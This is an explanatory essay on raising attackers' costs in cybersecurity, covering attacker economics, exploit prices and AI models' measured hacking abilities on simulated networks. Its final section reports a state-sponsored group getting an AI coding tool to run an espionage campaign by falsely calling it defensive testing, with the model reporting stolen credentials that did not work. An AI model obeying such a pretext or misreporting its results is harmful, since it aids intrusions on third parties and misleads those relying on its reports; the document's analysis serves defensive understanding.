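# Raising Attackers' Costs as a Goal of Cybersecurity

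## What it means to raise an attacker's costs

In cybersecurity, cost imposition is any defensive action that raises what an attacker must spend, risk or give up to reach a goal. The attacker may be a criminal gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom, or a state agency that copies another country's weapon designs. Both have budgets, staff and other things they could be doing, so a defender who cannot keep every intruder out can still make intrusion slower, more expensive, riskier or less rewarding, in the hope that fewer attackers try and fewer succeed. People usually contrast cost imposition with prevention, which aims to make a given attack fail whatever the attacker spends.

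Manufacturers build safes to resist an attacker for a rated number of minutes. US agencies keep classified papers in steel cabinets that they must order through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing arm. GSA (2026) lists the Class 5 cabinet, which it approves for documents up to Top Secret, at 10 man-minutes against forced entry, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry. Forced entry means drilling or prying that anyone would notice. Covert entry leaves marks that only a trained inspector would find, and surreptitious entry leaves none that even an inspector would find.

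The cabinet won't keep out a burglar with the right tools. By these figures, it delays him by ten minutes, or five if two burglars can split the work. Whether that is enough depends on how often a guard walks past. A thief who wants nobody to notice needs twenty hours, which is 120 times as long. The cabinet is therefore a poor defence against a smash-and-grab but a good one against a spy who wants to read the papers and have the owner go on trusting them. GSA also approves the Class 6 cabinet for Top Secret papers, although that cabinet has no forced-entry requirement.

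Ratings also go out of date. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists the Class 2 cabinet, which manufacturers produced from 1954 to 1970, as resisting forced entry for 5 minutes and any quieter method for 20 minutes. The cabinet's approval expired in October 2024.

### The work factor

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT gave an early version of the same idea for computing in their 1975 tutorial on protecting stored information. After setting out eight design principles, they added two from physical security that they thought fit computers imperfectly. One was the work factor, the principle that designers should compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker.

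Their example was a four-letter password, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. Someone typing guesses at a terminal, at an assumed five seconds each, would need 26 days without sleep to try them all, so four letters might be enough. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. Adding four more letters would keep that computer busy for about 58 hours, while the defender would only have to remember a longer word. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker. Its modern definition is an estimate of the effort or time that an adversary of specified expertise and resources would need to overcome a protective measure. This definition appears in the *Work Factor* entry of the IADC Lexicon, an oil-drilling industry glossary, which takes it from a US government glossary.

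Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt concerned protections that do not work like passwords. If a program checks every request for a file correctly, an intruder gains nothing by making a million requests a second instead of one. The intruder has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the programming, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take. This would favour prevention if systems could be built without flaws, but Saltzer and Schroeder reported that no one knew how to do so, and that penetration exercises against many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded. If there are always flaws, a computer's protection can be defeated with enough work, as the cabinet's can, but nobody can say in advance how much. The work lies in searching for a flaw. A successful search yields an exploit, a piece of code or a technique that uses a flaw to get past the owner's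 rules. The most prized sort is the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it (people use the word for the exploit as well).

Thirty years later, the US Defense Department had a concrete reason to consider attackers' costs. Someone, apparently in China, had been copying files from US networks in a series of thefts that officials called Titan Rain. *Imposing Costs on Cyber Attackers* (Lukasik, 2005), a paper for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, described the problem as the "free" attack, in which attackers face no penalty for trying and so can repeat an attempt until it works.

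He also separated measures that impose costs from those that are merely "profit-reducing". Cutting an intruder off halfway, moving files out of reach or planting false ones leaves the thief with less loot for the same effort. Prompt patching imposes costs by shortening the time in which a flaw is usable, and extra people watching a network do so by forcing intruders to spend working hours changing their cover identities. Lukasik also counted taking a machine off the open network as a cost, because the attacker must then give up on that machine or find another way in, such as an agent inside the building. The National Academies likewise warn that disconnection reduces access without ending it, so a measure that many people would call prevention actually imposes a large cost on the attacker.

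Lukasik then tried to rank defences by what they cost each side. He split an attack campaign into seven steps, from the decision to build a team to the attacks themselves, and listed 27 possible interventions. For each step that an intervention affected, he scored the defender's cost and the attacker's regret on a three-level scale. In 41 of the resulting 57 pairs (72 per cent), the defender's cost was lower than the attacker's regret. Only three pairs combined the lowest cost with the highest regret: identifying recruits, prosecuting selected attackers, and blocking access during an attack.

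The 72 per cent deserves little weight. The scores are one man's judgements, a medium cost to a government is not equivalent to a medium regret for a hacker, and he scored regret on the assumption that the intervention works. His subtotals also do not quite add up to 41. His argument for comparing relative costs is stronger. A rich defender can afford to spend more than a poor attacker, so comparing the absolute amounts they spend does not show which side bears the greater burden.

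### The kinds of cost

An attacker's costs include money, skilled labour and time. Attackers also lose tools when a defender who sees an exploit in use reports the flaw and gets it fixed for everyone. They risk exposure, and they give up work on other targets while they are busy with one.

| Cost | Criminal gang | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Comes straight out of profit | Matters little for a target the state badly wants |
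| Skilled labour | A gang can hire specialists, so this mostly turns into money | Scarce; training takes years and a larger budget does not shorten it much |
| Time | A slow job delays the next payday | Patient over secrets, pressed before a war |
| Tools lost once seen | Small loss if the tools are common ones | Large loss if a rare zero-day stops working on every target at once |
| Exposure | Arrest, for those whom police can reach | Lost access and diplomatic trouble, seldom a courtroom |
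| Other operations forgone | Easier victims left alone | Other intelligence not collected |

This is based more on reasoning than on measurement, and some groups fit both categories. *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers*, an Auburn University policy brief by Sridhar and Cilluffo, describes Russian ransomware gangs (groups that encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key) that the state leaves alone as long as they spare Russian companies and occasionally work for its intelligence services.

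The entries on labour have some support. Sridhar and Cilluffo describe a ransomware trade in which one group breaks in, another hosts the fake websites and a third writes the encryption software, so a gang can buy most of what it lacks, including the software. The software's writers are the hardest suppliers to replace, because it is difficult to encrypt a victim's files without using so much computing power that the victim notices. States train more of their own attackers. In Lukasik's model of an official programme, recruits start as young as ten and carry out supervised practice break-ins before joining a permanent team. He expected such teams to want a steady stream of results, whereas criminals would seek a few large hauls.

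He also pointed out that the Titan Rain thieves meant to stay hidden but were discovered, so from their side the thefts partly failed, whatever they took.

### The basic condition

A single inequality holds all of this together. An attack is worth making when

*pG* > *C* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of the attack, *q* the chance of being punished and *F* the punishment, all in the same unit, usually money. The left side is the expected gain. The attacker pays *C* win or lose, but suffers *F* only some of the time, so *F* counts in proportion to *q*. An attacker with many possible victims will also ask whether another one pays better.

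In a hypothetical case, a gang sees a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 ransom, so *pG* is $50,000. The attack costs $20,000 (*C*). The gang also faces a 1 per cent chance of a prison term it would pay $1 million to avoid, so *qF* is $10,000. The expected gain of $50,000 exceeds the combined $30,000, so the gang attacks. The defender could prevent this by halving *p*, raising *C* above $40,000, helping the police raise *q* above 3 per cent, or keeping good backups that cut the likely ransom to $250,000.

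Lukasik's "free" attack is the case in which *C* and *qF* are both close to zero. An attack is then worth trying however small its chance of success, and the attacker can keep repeating it. If tries are independent and one in a hundred works, 300 tries have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If each try costs $1,000, the expected cost of a success is *C*/*p*, or $100,000. Lowering *p* therefore also raises the expected cost of a success for an attacker who can keep trying.

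Most defensive actions move more than one symbol:

- Patching and better-built software lower *p*, and raise *C* because the attacker has to look for another flaw.
- Watching the network and throwing intruders out lowers *p*. It also raises *C*, since the defender now knows the tools, and it may produce the evidence that raises *q*.
- False files and backups lower *G*.
- A reliable record of every break-in lowers *G* as well, if the owner can act on it. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a tactical plan: once the owner knows that it has leaked, a new plan makes the stolen one worthless.
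- Seizing the attackers' servers raises *C*.
- Arrests raise *q*, and longer sentences raise *F*.

American policy writers often reserve the phrase "imposing costs" for the last two. Sridhar and Cilluffo do this and call the rest hardening, though they say hardening also makes attacks more expensive.

At present *qF* is small for most cybercriminals. Sridhar and Cilluffo cite an estimate that police arrested and charged someone in less than 1 per cent of cybercrimes in 2018, against over 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent ones. With *q* at 1 per cent, a punishment must be a hundred times as large as the profit it is meant to cancel. Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. The National Academies distinguish the computer behind an attack, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. To stop an attack in progress, a defender needs to identify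 the computer, but to deter the next attack by threatening a penalty, the defender needs to identify the responsible party. Measures that change *p*, *C* or *G* mostly avoid the need for this identification.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which variable changed. When the US Justice Department and foreign partners took down LockBit, a leading ransomware group, ransomware activity fell by 30 per cent, according to the security firm Arctic Wolf. Sridhar and Cilluffo attribute the fall to fear of getting caught, which would mean *q* rose. A rise in *C* could equally explain it, since criminals who relied on LockBit's software and servers had to find replacements.

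### Never trying, giving up and paying more

A defender who says that higher costs "worked" may mean that the attacker never tried, gave up partway, or got in later and at greater expense. A measure that helps bring about one of these outcomes may do nothing for another.

Attackers decide whether to try by estimating the values in the inequality beforehand, so a defence that no outsider suspects cannot affect that decision. Discouraging an attempt is called deterrence. It is deterrence by denial if the attacker expects to fail or gain too little, and deterrence by punishment if the attacker expects to be harmed in return. The National Academies treat deterrence by denial as a welcome side effect of ordinary defence, which makes intruders less successful and may persuade some not to try.

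An attacker is harder to deter partway through an attack than before it starts, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Suppose the same gang, with its expected gain of $50,000, faces an added barrier that costs $25,000 to get past. If the gang knew of the barrier beforehand, it would expect total costs of $55,000 and would not attack. But if it discovers the barrier only after spending $15,000 of the planned $20,000, its remaining costs are $5,000 of planned work, $25,000 for the barrier and $10,000 of expected punishment. That total of $40,000 is less than its expected gain, so the gang spends the extra $25,000 and continues the attack on the victim. It has even more reason to continue if the steps already completed have improved its chance of success.

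Lukasik's three levels of regret apply to attacks that have already begun. At the lowest level, the attacker finds a work-around. At the middle level, a serious setback sends the attacker back to an earlier step. At the highest level, which is the only clear win for the defender, the operation collapses and exposes the team and its sponsor.

Delaying an attacker's success helps the defender more when *G* shrinks quickly. A battle plan is useless to the enemy once the battle is over. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, keep their value longer because whoever copies them can run the model, and they lose value mainly as better models appear. A thief who needs an extra year to steal them gets a model that is a year older, and has used a year of skilled labour that could have gone into stealing from someone else.

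The evidence for these three outcomes is also uneven. An attack that nobody attempted leaves no trace, so researchers have to infer deterrence from a drop in attacks, as with LockBit. An abandoned intrusion can look the same as one in which the attacker is still present but inactive. Only the attacker's financial records show the extra expense, and defenders rarely see them.

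## When an attack pays for the attacker

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Most neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in a given year. Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2013), set out to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* Security engineers usually picture an attacker who tries one method after another against a single victim until something works. The victim would have to block every method to stop such an attacker, and most people don't.

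Most people never face such an attacker either. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, supposes that the world has two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers. There would still be a thousand internet users for each cybercriminal. An attacker with that many possible victims has to choose among them and make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail.

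That requirement rules out many attacks that would work. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, so an attacker who learned the names of people's dogs could get into an occasional account. But Florêncio and Herley point out that finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attacker with one victim in mind looks for that victim's weakest point, whereas one who targets a crowd pays for every attempt, including failed attempts on careful people. If there are too few careless people for the proceeds to cover all the attempts, the attack is unprofitable and the careless are protected too. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence.

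All of this depends on attempts costing something. Herley argues that if they were free, spam would drown out all other email. Much of the cost comes after the break-in. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they notice them, so a thief with stolen passwords needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Thieves run out of mules long before they run out of passwords, which would explain why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

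Herley's account of how little attackers can earn is now dated. He treated ransomware as one possible strategy, which worked best on people without good backups. It has since grown into the specialised trade that Sridhar and Cilluffo describe, perhaps because the victim pays the attackers directly, so they don't have to find a buyer for what they steal. Ransomware raises the gain from a successful attack, but the gang still has to cover the cost of its failed ones.

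### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds very little to its cost. In symbols, C(2*N*) ≪ 2C(*N*), where C(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people. Examples include spam, worms, and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. Looking up someone's old school to answer a password-reset question is targeted, as is any attack that requires standing near the victim's screen.

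Scalable attacks reach huge numbers of people and earn very little from each. In *The Economics of Spam*, Schneier quotes researchers who infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and watched part of it send almost 350 million emails in 26 days. The emails produced 28 sales, one for every 12.5 million sent, worth $2,731.88 in total. MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, gives a retail price of $60 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost about $21,000, so it could only have been profitable for someone who ran the network and could send the emails for much less.

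*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) assumes that the campaign broke even, which puts the cost of the 350 million emails at about $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends one hour at the minimum wage on each victim could reach 386 people, while the spammer reaches roughly 900,000 times as many.

A higher success rate alone won't make up for a targeted attacker's smaller reach. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, a 4.5-fold improvement. Spammers can't easily personalise their emails too, because at their margins it would have to cost no more than a few thousandths of a cent per email. The targeted attacker needs victims worth far more than average. If a scalable attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and the targeted attacker's victims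 are worth 1,000 times as much each, the targeted attacker still needs ten times the success rate to earn as much.

The attacker also has to recognise profitable victims from the outside. It helps her that wealth is concentrated among few people and often visible, but a rich person is a good target only if she can get the money out. Attacking anyone without visible and extractable wealth wastes her time, even if their passwords are weak.

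A targeted attack becomes scalable if a criminal automates the work on each victim. Defenders can do the reverse. Modern operating systems shuffle where a program keeps its data in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location no longer works unchanged on every machine. Herley counts this as turning scalable attacks into non-scalable ones.

### Finding the few who pay

If an attack costs $500 per target, and 1 per cent of targets would yield $20,000 each while the rest would yield nothing, an attacker who cannot tell them apart brings in an average of $200 per attack and loses $300. The attacker therefore has no financial reason to attack, and even the targets that would have yielded $20,000 are left alone.

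If AI did the work, the cost might fall to $5 per target. The average gain would still be $200, so each attack would earn $195 on average, and it would pay to attack everybody even though nobody's defences had changed.

This is the basic condition, *pG* > *C* + *qF*, applied to a population. Herley leaves out *qF* as negligible and replaces *p*, the chance of success, with *d*, the density of profitable targets. This is the share of the population on whom the attack would work and yield money. Attacking everyone pays if *d* > *C*/*G*. If attacking each target costs $500, the density has to exceed 2.5 per cent, and at $5 it has to exceed one in 4,000.

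An attacker who fails this test can still try to pick out better prospects. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this choice as a classification problem with imperfect information. The attacker scores people on visible traits, such as their address or job, and attacks those who score above a threshold. Each false positive, a person who is attacked but yields nothing, costs the attacker *C*. A high threshold reduces false positives but misses many people who would have paid.

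If a rule selects a share *t* of the profitable targets and a share *f* of the unprofitable ones, the average profit per member of the population is

*d* · *t* · (*G* − *C*) − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*

In the $500 example, the attacker can expect a profit only if the rule selects profitable targets at more than 2.5 times the rate of unprofitable ones. An attacker might achieve that by using postcodes. If the density of profitable targets falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the required ratio rises to nearly 26.

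Herley works through a tenfold fall of this kind. His attacker scores potential targets and, given one profitable and one unprofitable target, scores the profitable one higher 90 per cent of the time. The net gain from a successful attack is nine times the cost of an attack. The table applies his selection rates to a population of 10,000, with an attack that costs $100 and brings in $1,000 when it succeeds.

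| Profitable targets in the population | Profitable targets attacked | Unprofitable targets attacked | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | 818 | 1,638 | $572,400 |
| 100 (1 per cent), same threshold | 82 | 1,802 | −$106,400 |
| 100 (1 per cent), best threshold | 34 | 129 | $17,700 |

If there are only a tenth as many profitable targets, an attacker who keeps the same threshold for choosing whom to attack brings in a tenth as much revenue and spends slightly more on false positives. The attacker has to be more selective, and so gives up two-thirds of the profitable targets that remain. The number of victims falls 24-fold and the profit about 32-fold.

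The effect grows as profitable targets become rarer. Herley calculates that when a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attack, the number of victims drops about a thousandfold if the density of these targets falls from one in 100,000 people to one in a million. Even at one in 100,000, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 people who would pay, but the attacker can profitably find only a handful of them.

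Those figures assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves, and nobody has measured a real criminal's scoring method. But whatever the method, a tenfold fall in density cuts the attacker's best achievable profit by at least a factor of ten, because any threshold would bring in a tenth of the money without saving anything on false positives.

Real attackers probably do worse than those in the model, who know the density and have a well-tuned score. Tuning a score takes many examples of people who paid, and when such people are rare, attackers need a good score to find them. Real attackers can also run out of money before an attack succeeds, even if it is profitable on average. Suppose each try costs $20 and has a one in a thousand chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 has a 60 per cent chance of spending it all without a success, and couldn't tell from those failures whether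 the attack was unprofitable or just unlucky.

A defender can lower the density without making anyone more secure. One way is to add fake targets, such as the phantom bank accounts Herley suggests, which look real but only waste the attacker's effort. Another is to increase variety, so that the same number of vulnerable people are split among 20 different attacks instead of all being vulnerable to one. An attacker then has to search for each small group separately. In Herley's example, this reduces the share who become victims from 34 per cent to about 2 per cent.

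### Why scam letters are implausible

False positives may also explain why so many advance-fee scammers mention Nigeria. In this scam, a stranger emails to offer a share of a fortune and then asks for a series of payments to release it. Many people now recognise the story as a joke about Nigeria. Yet when Herley looked at a website that collects these emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. Scammers who make up the fortune could surely also claim that it is in a less suspicious place, such as Switzerland.

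Sending scam emails costs almost nothing. The main expense is the days or weeks the scammer spends corresponding with each person who replies, and most of those people become suspicious before they pay. Suppose that each correspondence costs $50 of the scammer's time and each victim pays $3,000. A plausible letter draws 10,000 replies, of which 20 lead to payment, so it brings in $60,000 and costs $500,000. A ridiculous letter draws 200 replies, of which 10 lead to payment, so it brings in $30,000 and costs $10,000. The ridiculous letter makes a $20,000 profit with half as many victims, while the plausible one loses $440,000.

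Herley argues that an absurd story helps scammers identify gullible people. A scammer cannot observe gullibility, but anyone who replies to such a story has demonstrated it. Herley did not test this explanation on scammers' accounts, and the emails would look much the same if scammers simply copied each other. Still, copying alone would not explain why the absurd version has lasted, and a scammer whose emails lost money would presumably stop sending them.

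### What criminals leave alone

If attackers economise in this way, they should leave many usable weaknesses alone. Turning a newly published flaw into a working exploit takes effort, and an attacker whose old exploit still works on enough machines has little reason to make that effort. Allodi, Massacci and Williams looked for this pattern in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, using the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. They compared successive attacks on the same software on the same computer, and found that more than two years passed before the later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. Earlier studies they cite found that criminals used at most a few hundred of about 50,000 known flaws.

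Symantec could record only the attacks its products recognised, so these figures describe mass attackers and would tend to miss a spy with an unknown exploit. Some criminals are exceptions too. Allodi and colleagues cite work on chip-and-PIN card fraud, where attackers adopt new methods quickly.

Industrial control systems are a harder test, because here the weaknesses are severe and the possible damage is great. These are the small computers that run machinery in factories and utilities and manage the heating in large buildings. Security researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would go after those on the open internet, many of which accept commands from anyone. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, set out to learn why it hadn't happened. (A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is the kind that runs a factory machine. Mirai is malicious software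 that hijacks routers and webcams by the hundred thousand.)

They tracked more than 10,000 of these devices, out of a population of nearly 100,000, over four years up to March 2020. Fewer than 25 per cent ever received a software update, and among the Siemens and Allen-Bradley factory controllers, fewer than 2 per cent did. Over 60 per cent of the devices stayed online at the same address for years, so an attacker would have had plenty of time.

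Hardly anyone used it. A security company, SecuriOT, gave the researchers a year of records from 120 decoy systems in 22 countries. About 1,000 of the 80,000 interactions were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. Nine of those attempts used an industrial protocol, and the rest were versions of Mirai trying to break into a decoy router. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on hacker forums and found fewer than 30 relevant threads. They then checked the roughly 150,000 addresses from which Mirai was spreading each day. Fewer than 1 per cent also hosted an industrial device, and none of the infected machines was looking for other industrial devices.

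The forum search is the weakest of these because it covered only public forums and the researchers excluded non-English posts, including Russian ones. But the evidence from decoys and infected machines does not depend on what language criminals write in, and it supports the same conclusion.

Dodson and colleagues explain the lack of interest by costs and gains:

- The devices come from dozens of manufacturers, and the largest group from one maker numbers under 10,000, against 1.2 billion connected devices in homes. This is Herley's variety at work, although nobody planned it.
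- Buying equipment to develop and test an attack can cost thousands of dollars, and the work takes rare expertise.
- The devices hold little worth stealing and have little computing power to hijack. A factory can treat a controller that a criminal has encrypted as a broken one and replace it.
- Police have pursued people who attacked industrial systems more successfully than they have pursued most cybercriminals.

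The explanation is plausible, but the data show only that criminals were uninterested, not why. The researchers drew up their list of conditions from well-known attacks that had spread widely, such as Mirai and the WannaCry ransomware, so the list is little help in judging how often the same conditions hold and no attack follows. They also expected the protection to wear off as manufacturers moved to shared software and more powerful hardware, which would make the devices more alike and more useful to criminals.

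Ransomware gangs have stopped production at industrial companies such as Norsk Hydro without needing to learn how the machinery worked. They encrypted ordinary Windows computers with tools they could use on any other business.

### When the target is already chosen

Dodson and colleagues excluded Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, because it was a targeted attack. Whoever built it wanted to damage particular machines and did not need a market of 100,000 devices, so the fragmentation and poor resale value that seem to have deterred criminals did not matter.

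A spy agency that has already chosen its target does not have to sort profitable targets from unprofitable ones. In the earlier example, a gang attacking at random had to spend $50,000 to find one target worth $20,000. An agency that wants one particular company's files, and knows that the same attack would work there, spends $500. It spends nothing on attacking unprofitable companies, so adding more of them to the population does not protect the one it wants.

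The agency also doesn't need to make money from the attack. It can read the files itself, so it needs no money mule or buyer. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money, and notes that if the gain were infinite or the attack free, the victim would again have to block every possible method. No agency has infinite funds or staff, so a high enough cost could still deter one. How high depends on how much the state values the target, such as a weapon design or the weights of an AI model.

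## What attacks cost and how AI is changing the price

Whether a cost is high enough to deter an attacker depends on what attacks already cost. Attackers don't publish what they spend, so researchers estimate it from exploit prices and the hours skilled people need to break in. Each measure omits some costs, and AI is reducing some costs much faster than others.

### The cost to break

Software makers have long struggled to show customers that one product is safer than another. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost, in dollars, for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it.

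A company could measure its product's cost to break by offering rewards. Suppose it offers $10,000 for each new exploit and fixes every reported flaw. When the reports stop, the cost to break is presumably at least $10,000, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have claimed the money. The company could also offer $10,000 for an exploit against a rival's product. If someone sells it one, a criminal could have bought it at the same price, so the rival product's cost to break is at most $10,000.

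The method works only if the people who can find flaws want the reward, and a spy agency that finds a flaw will probably keep it secret. An attacker can also use one exploit in many attacks. Schechter noted that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The measure also leaves out the later costs of hiding inside the network, finding the right files and, for a criminal, getting the money out.

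### What exploits sell for

Around the end of 2005, Russian hackers charged $4,000 for an exploit for a flaw in how Windows handled an image format. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) treated that price as a proxy for the strength of the software. But the hackers sold the exploit to anyone who could pay, so $4,000 was the price of one copy, and finding the flaw could have cost them far more or far less.

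*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) has better data on criminal prices, taken from a Russian forum that Allodi joined under a false identity. In 2013, after the police arrested a prominent member, the forum removed inactive members, including Allodi, who spent more than six months building a reputation on related forums to get back in.

He recorded the prices of 38 packages. Renting an exploit kit, a service that bundles several exploits, cost $694 on average for three weeks. Standalone exploits averaged $2,973, and the most expensive cost $8,000. All the exploits used flaws that were already public. Half of the standalone exploits arrived more than 75 days after the flaw was published, and half of those in kits more than 294 days after. These are therefore the prices of attacking people who haven't updated their software.

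Allodi then compared the prices with Symantec's records of attacks. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a large scale halved. Odds of one to four (a 20 per cent chance) would become one to eight (11 per cent). This is some of the most direct evidence that criminals respond to what an attack costs, but it covers only mass attacks and is only a correlation. Sellers may charge more for exploits that few people want.

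Brokers, who buy zero-days for resale, offer a thousand times as much. In 2026 the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for a set of exploits that together take over an iPhone, up to $5 million for the Android equivalent, and $3 million for Chrome, according to lucavauda's *Failure got cheap*. Apple, which buys flaws to fix them, announced in October 2025 that it would pay up to $2 million for the most serious kind, before bonuses.

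These offers don't measure what an exploit costs to produce. By Schechter's reasoning, the cost to break is at most the offer if someone accepts it and at least the offer if nobody does, but you can't tell from a price list whether anyone has accepted. The buyer is also paying for the exploit's value, which depends partly on how few others have it, so a researcher who got lucky and found one in a week could still ask for millions. Some of the money pays for later maintenance. Mark Dowd, a veteran vulnerability researcher quoted in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that people badly underestimate this work, because the seller has to check after every software update that the exploit still works.

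Offer prices are therefore a poor guide to how AI affects the cost of finding flaws. If finding flaws became ten times cheaper, a broker might not lower its offers until more sellers competed for them.

### The computing bill

Instead, testers often count the hours a human expert would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the length of the hacking tasks, measured in expert time, that AI models complete four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and by May two models had beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

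Hours of expert work don't convert neatly into money. A spy agency can buy extra computing time by next week, but it can't buy ten thousand extra hours of expert time that quickly, whatever its budget.

Some of the first detailed cost figures came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran many copies of the model, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. They gave each copy a program's source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability.

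About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets a stranger crash the machine over the network. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. In another test, the model used publicly known Linux flaws to build an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took under a day and cost under $2,000.

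Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a hijacked page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer.

These are one company's figures for its own product, and they cover computing but not the salaries of the researchers who designed the searches and checked the results. The $2,000 Anthropic spent also did not produce the kind of exploit Crowdfense values at $7 million, which has to work on a fully updated phone. Still, the figures show that a search that once took a rare specialist weeks now has a modest price.

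### Simulated break-ins

An exploit is only part of a break-in. To test the rest, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps, which include scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software, and end with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The models start with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

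The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results come from Help Net Security. Lucavauda reports the July result, which comes from a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its weights are published and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

| Model | Reported | Runs that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
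|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later test | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 in 10 | 17 |

The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

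AISI spent five months on a harder test called Zero Energy. Its designers tried to secure the network properly and planted no route to the goal, the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research department's administrator. The design's reviewers, who included Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

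Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 in computing for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 61 per cent between models that OpenAI released about ten weeks apart.

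Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made this easier than a real attack:

- The network ran automatic protection software on its machines, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm.
- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off.
- AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
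- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal servers that they should have had to break into first.

The $168 therefore covers getting from a foothold to the administrator's password while nobody is watching. A real attacker also has to get in, obtain a model that can be used for the attack, and avoid or outrun the defenders. The last of these may not have become much easier. In tests by Irregular, a security company, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

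### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators got the model to cooperate by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. By Anthropic's estimate, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, and people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the credentials the model reported obtaining did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

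If people still do 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets before it runs short of people again. This assumes that Anthropic's percentages fairly measure the operators' time. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used, and the company didn't say what the campaign cost.

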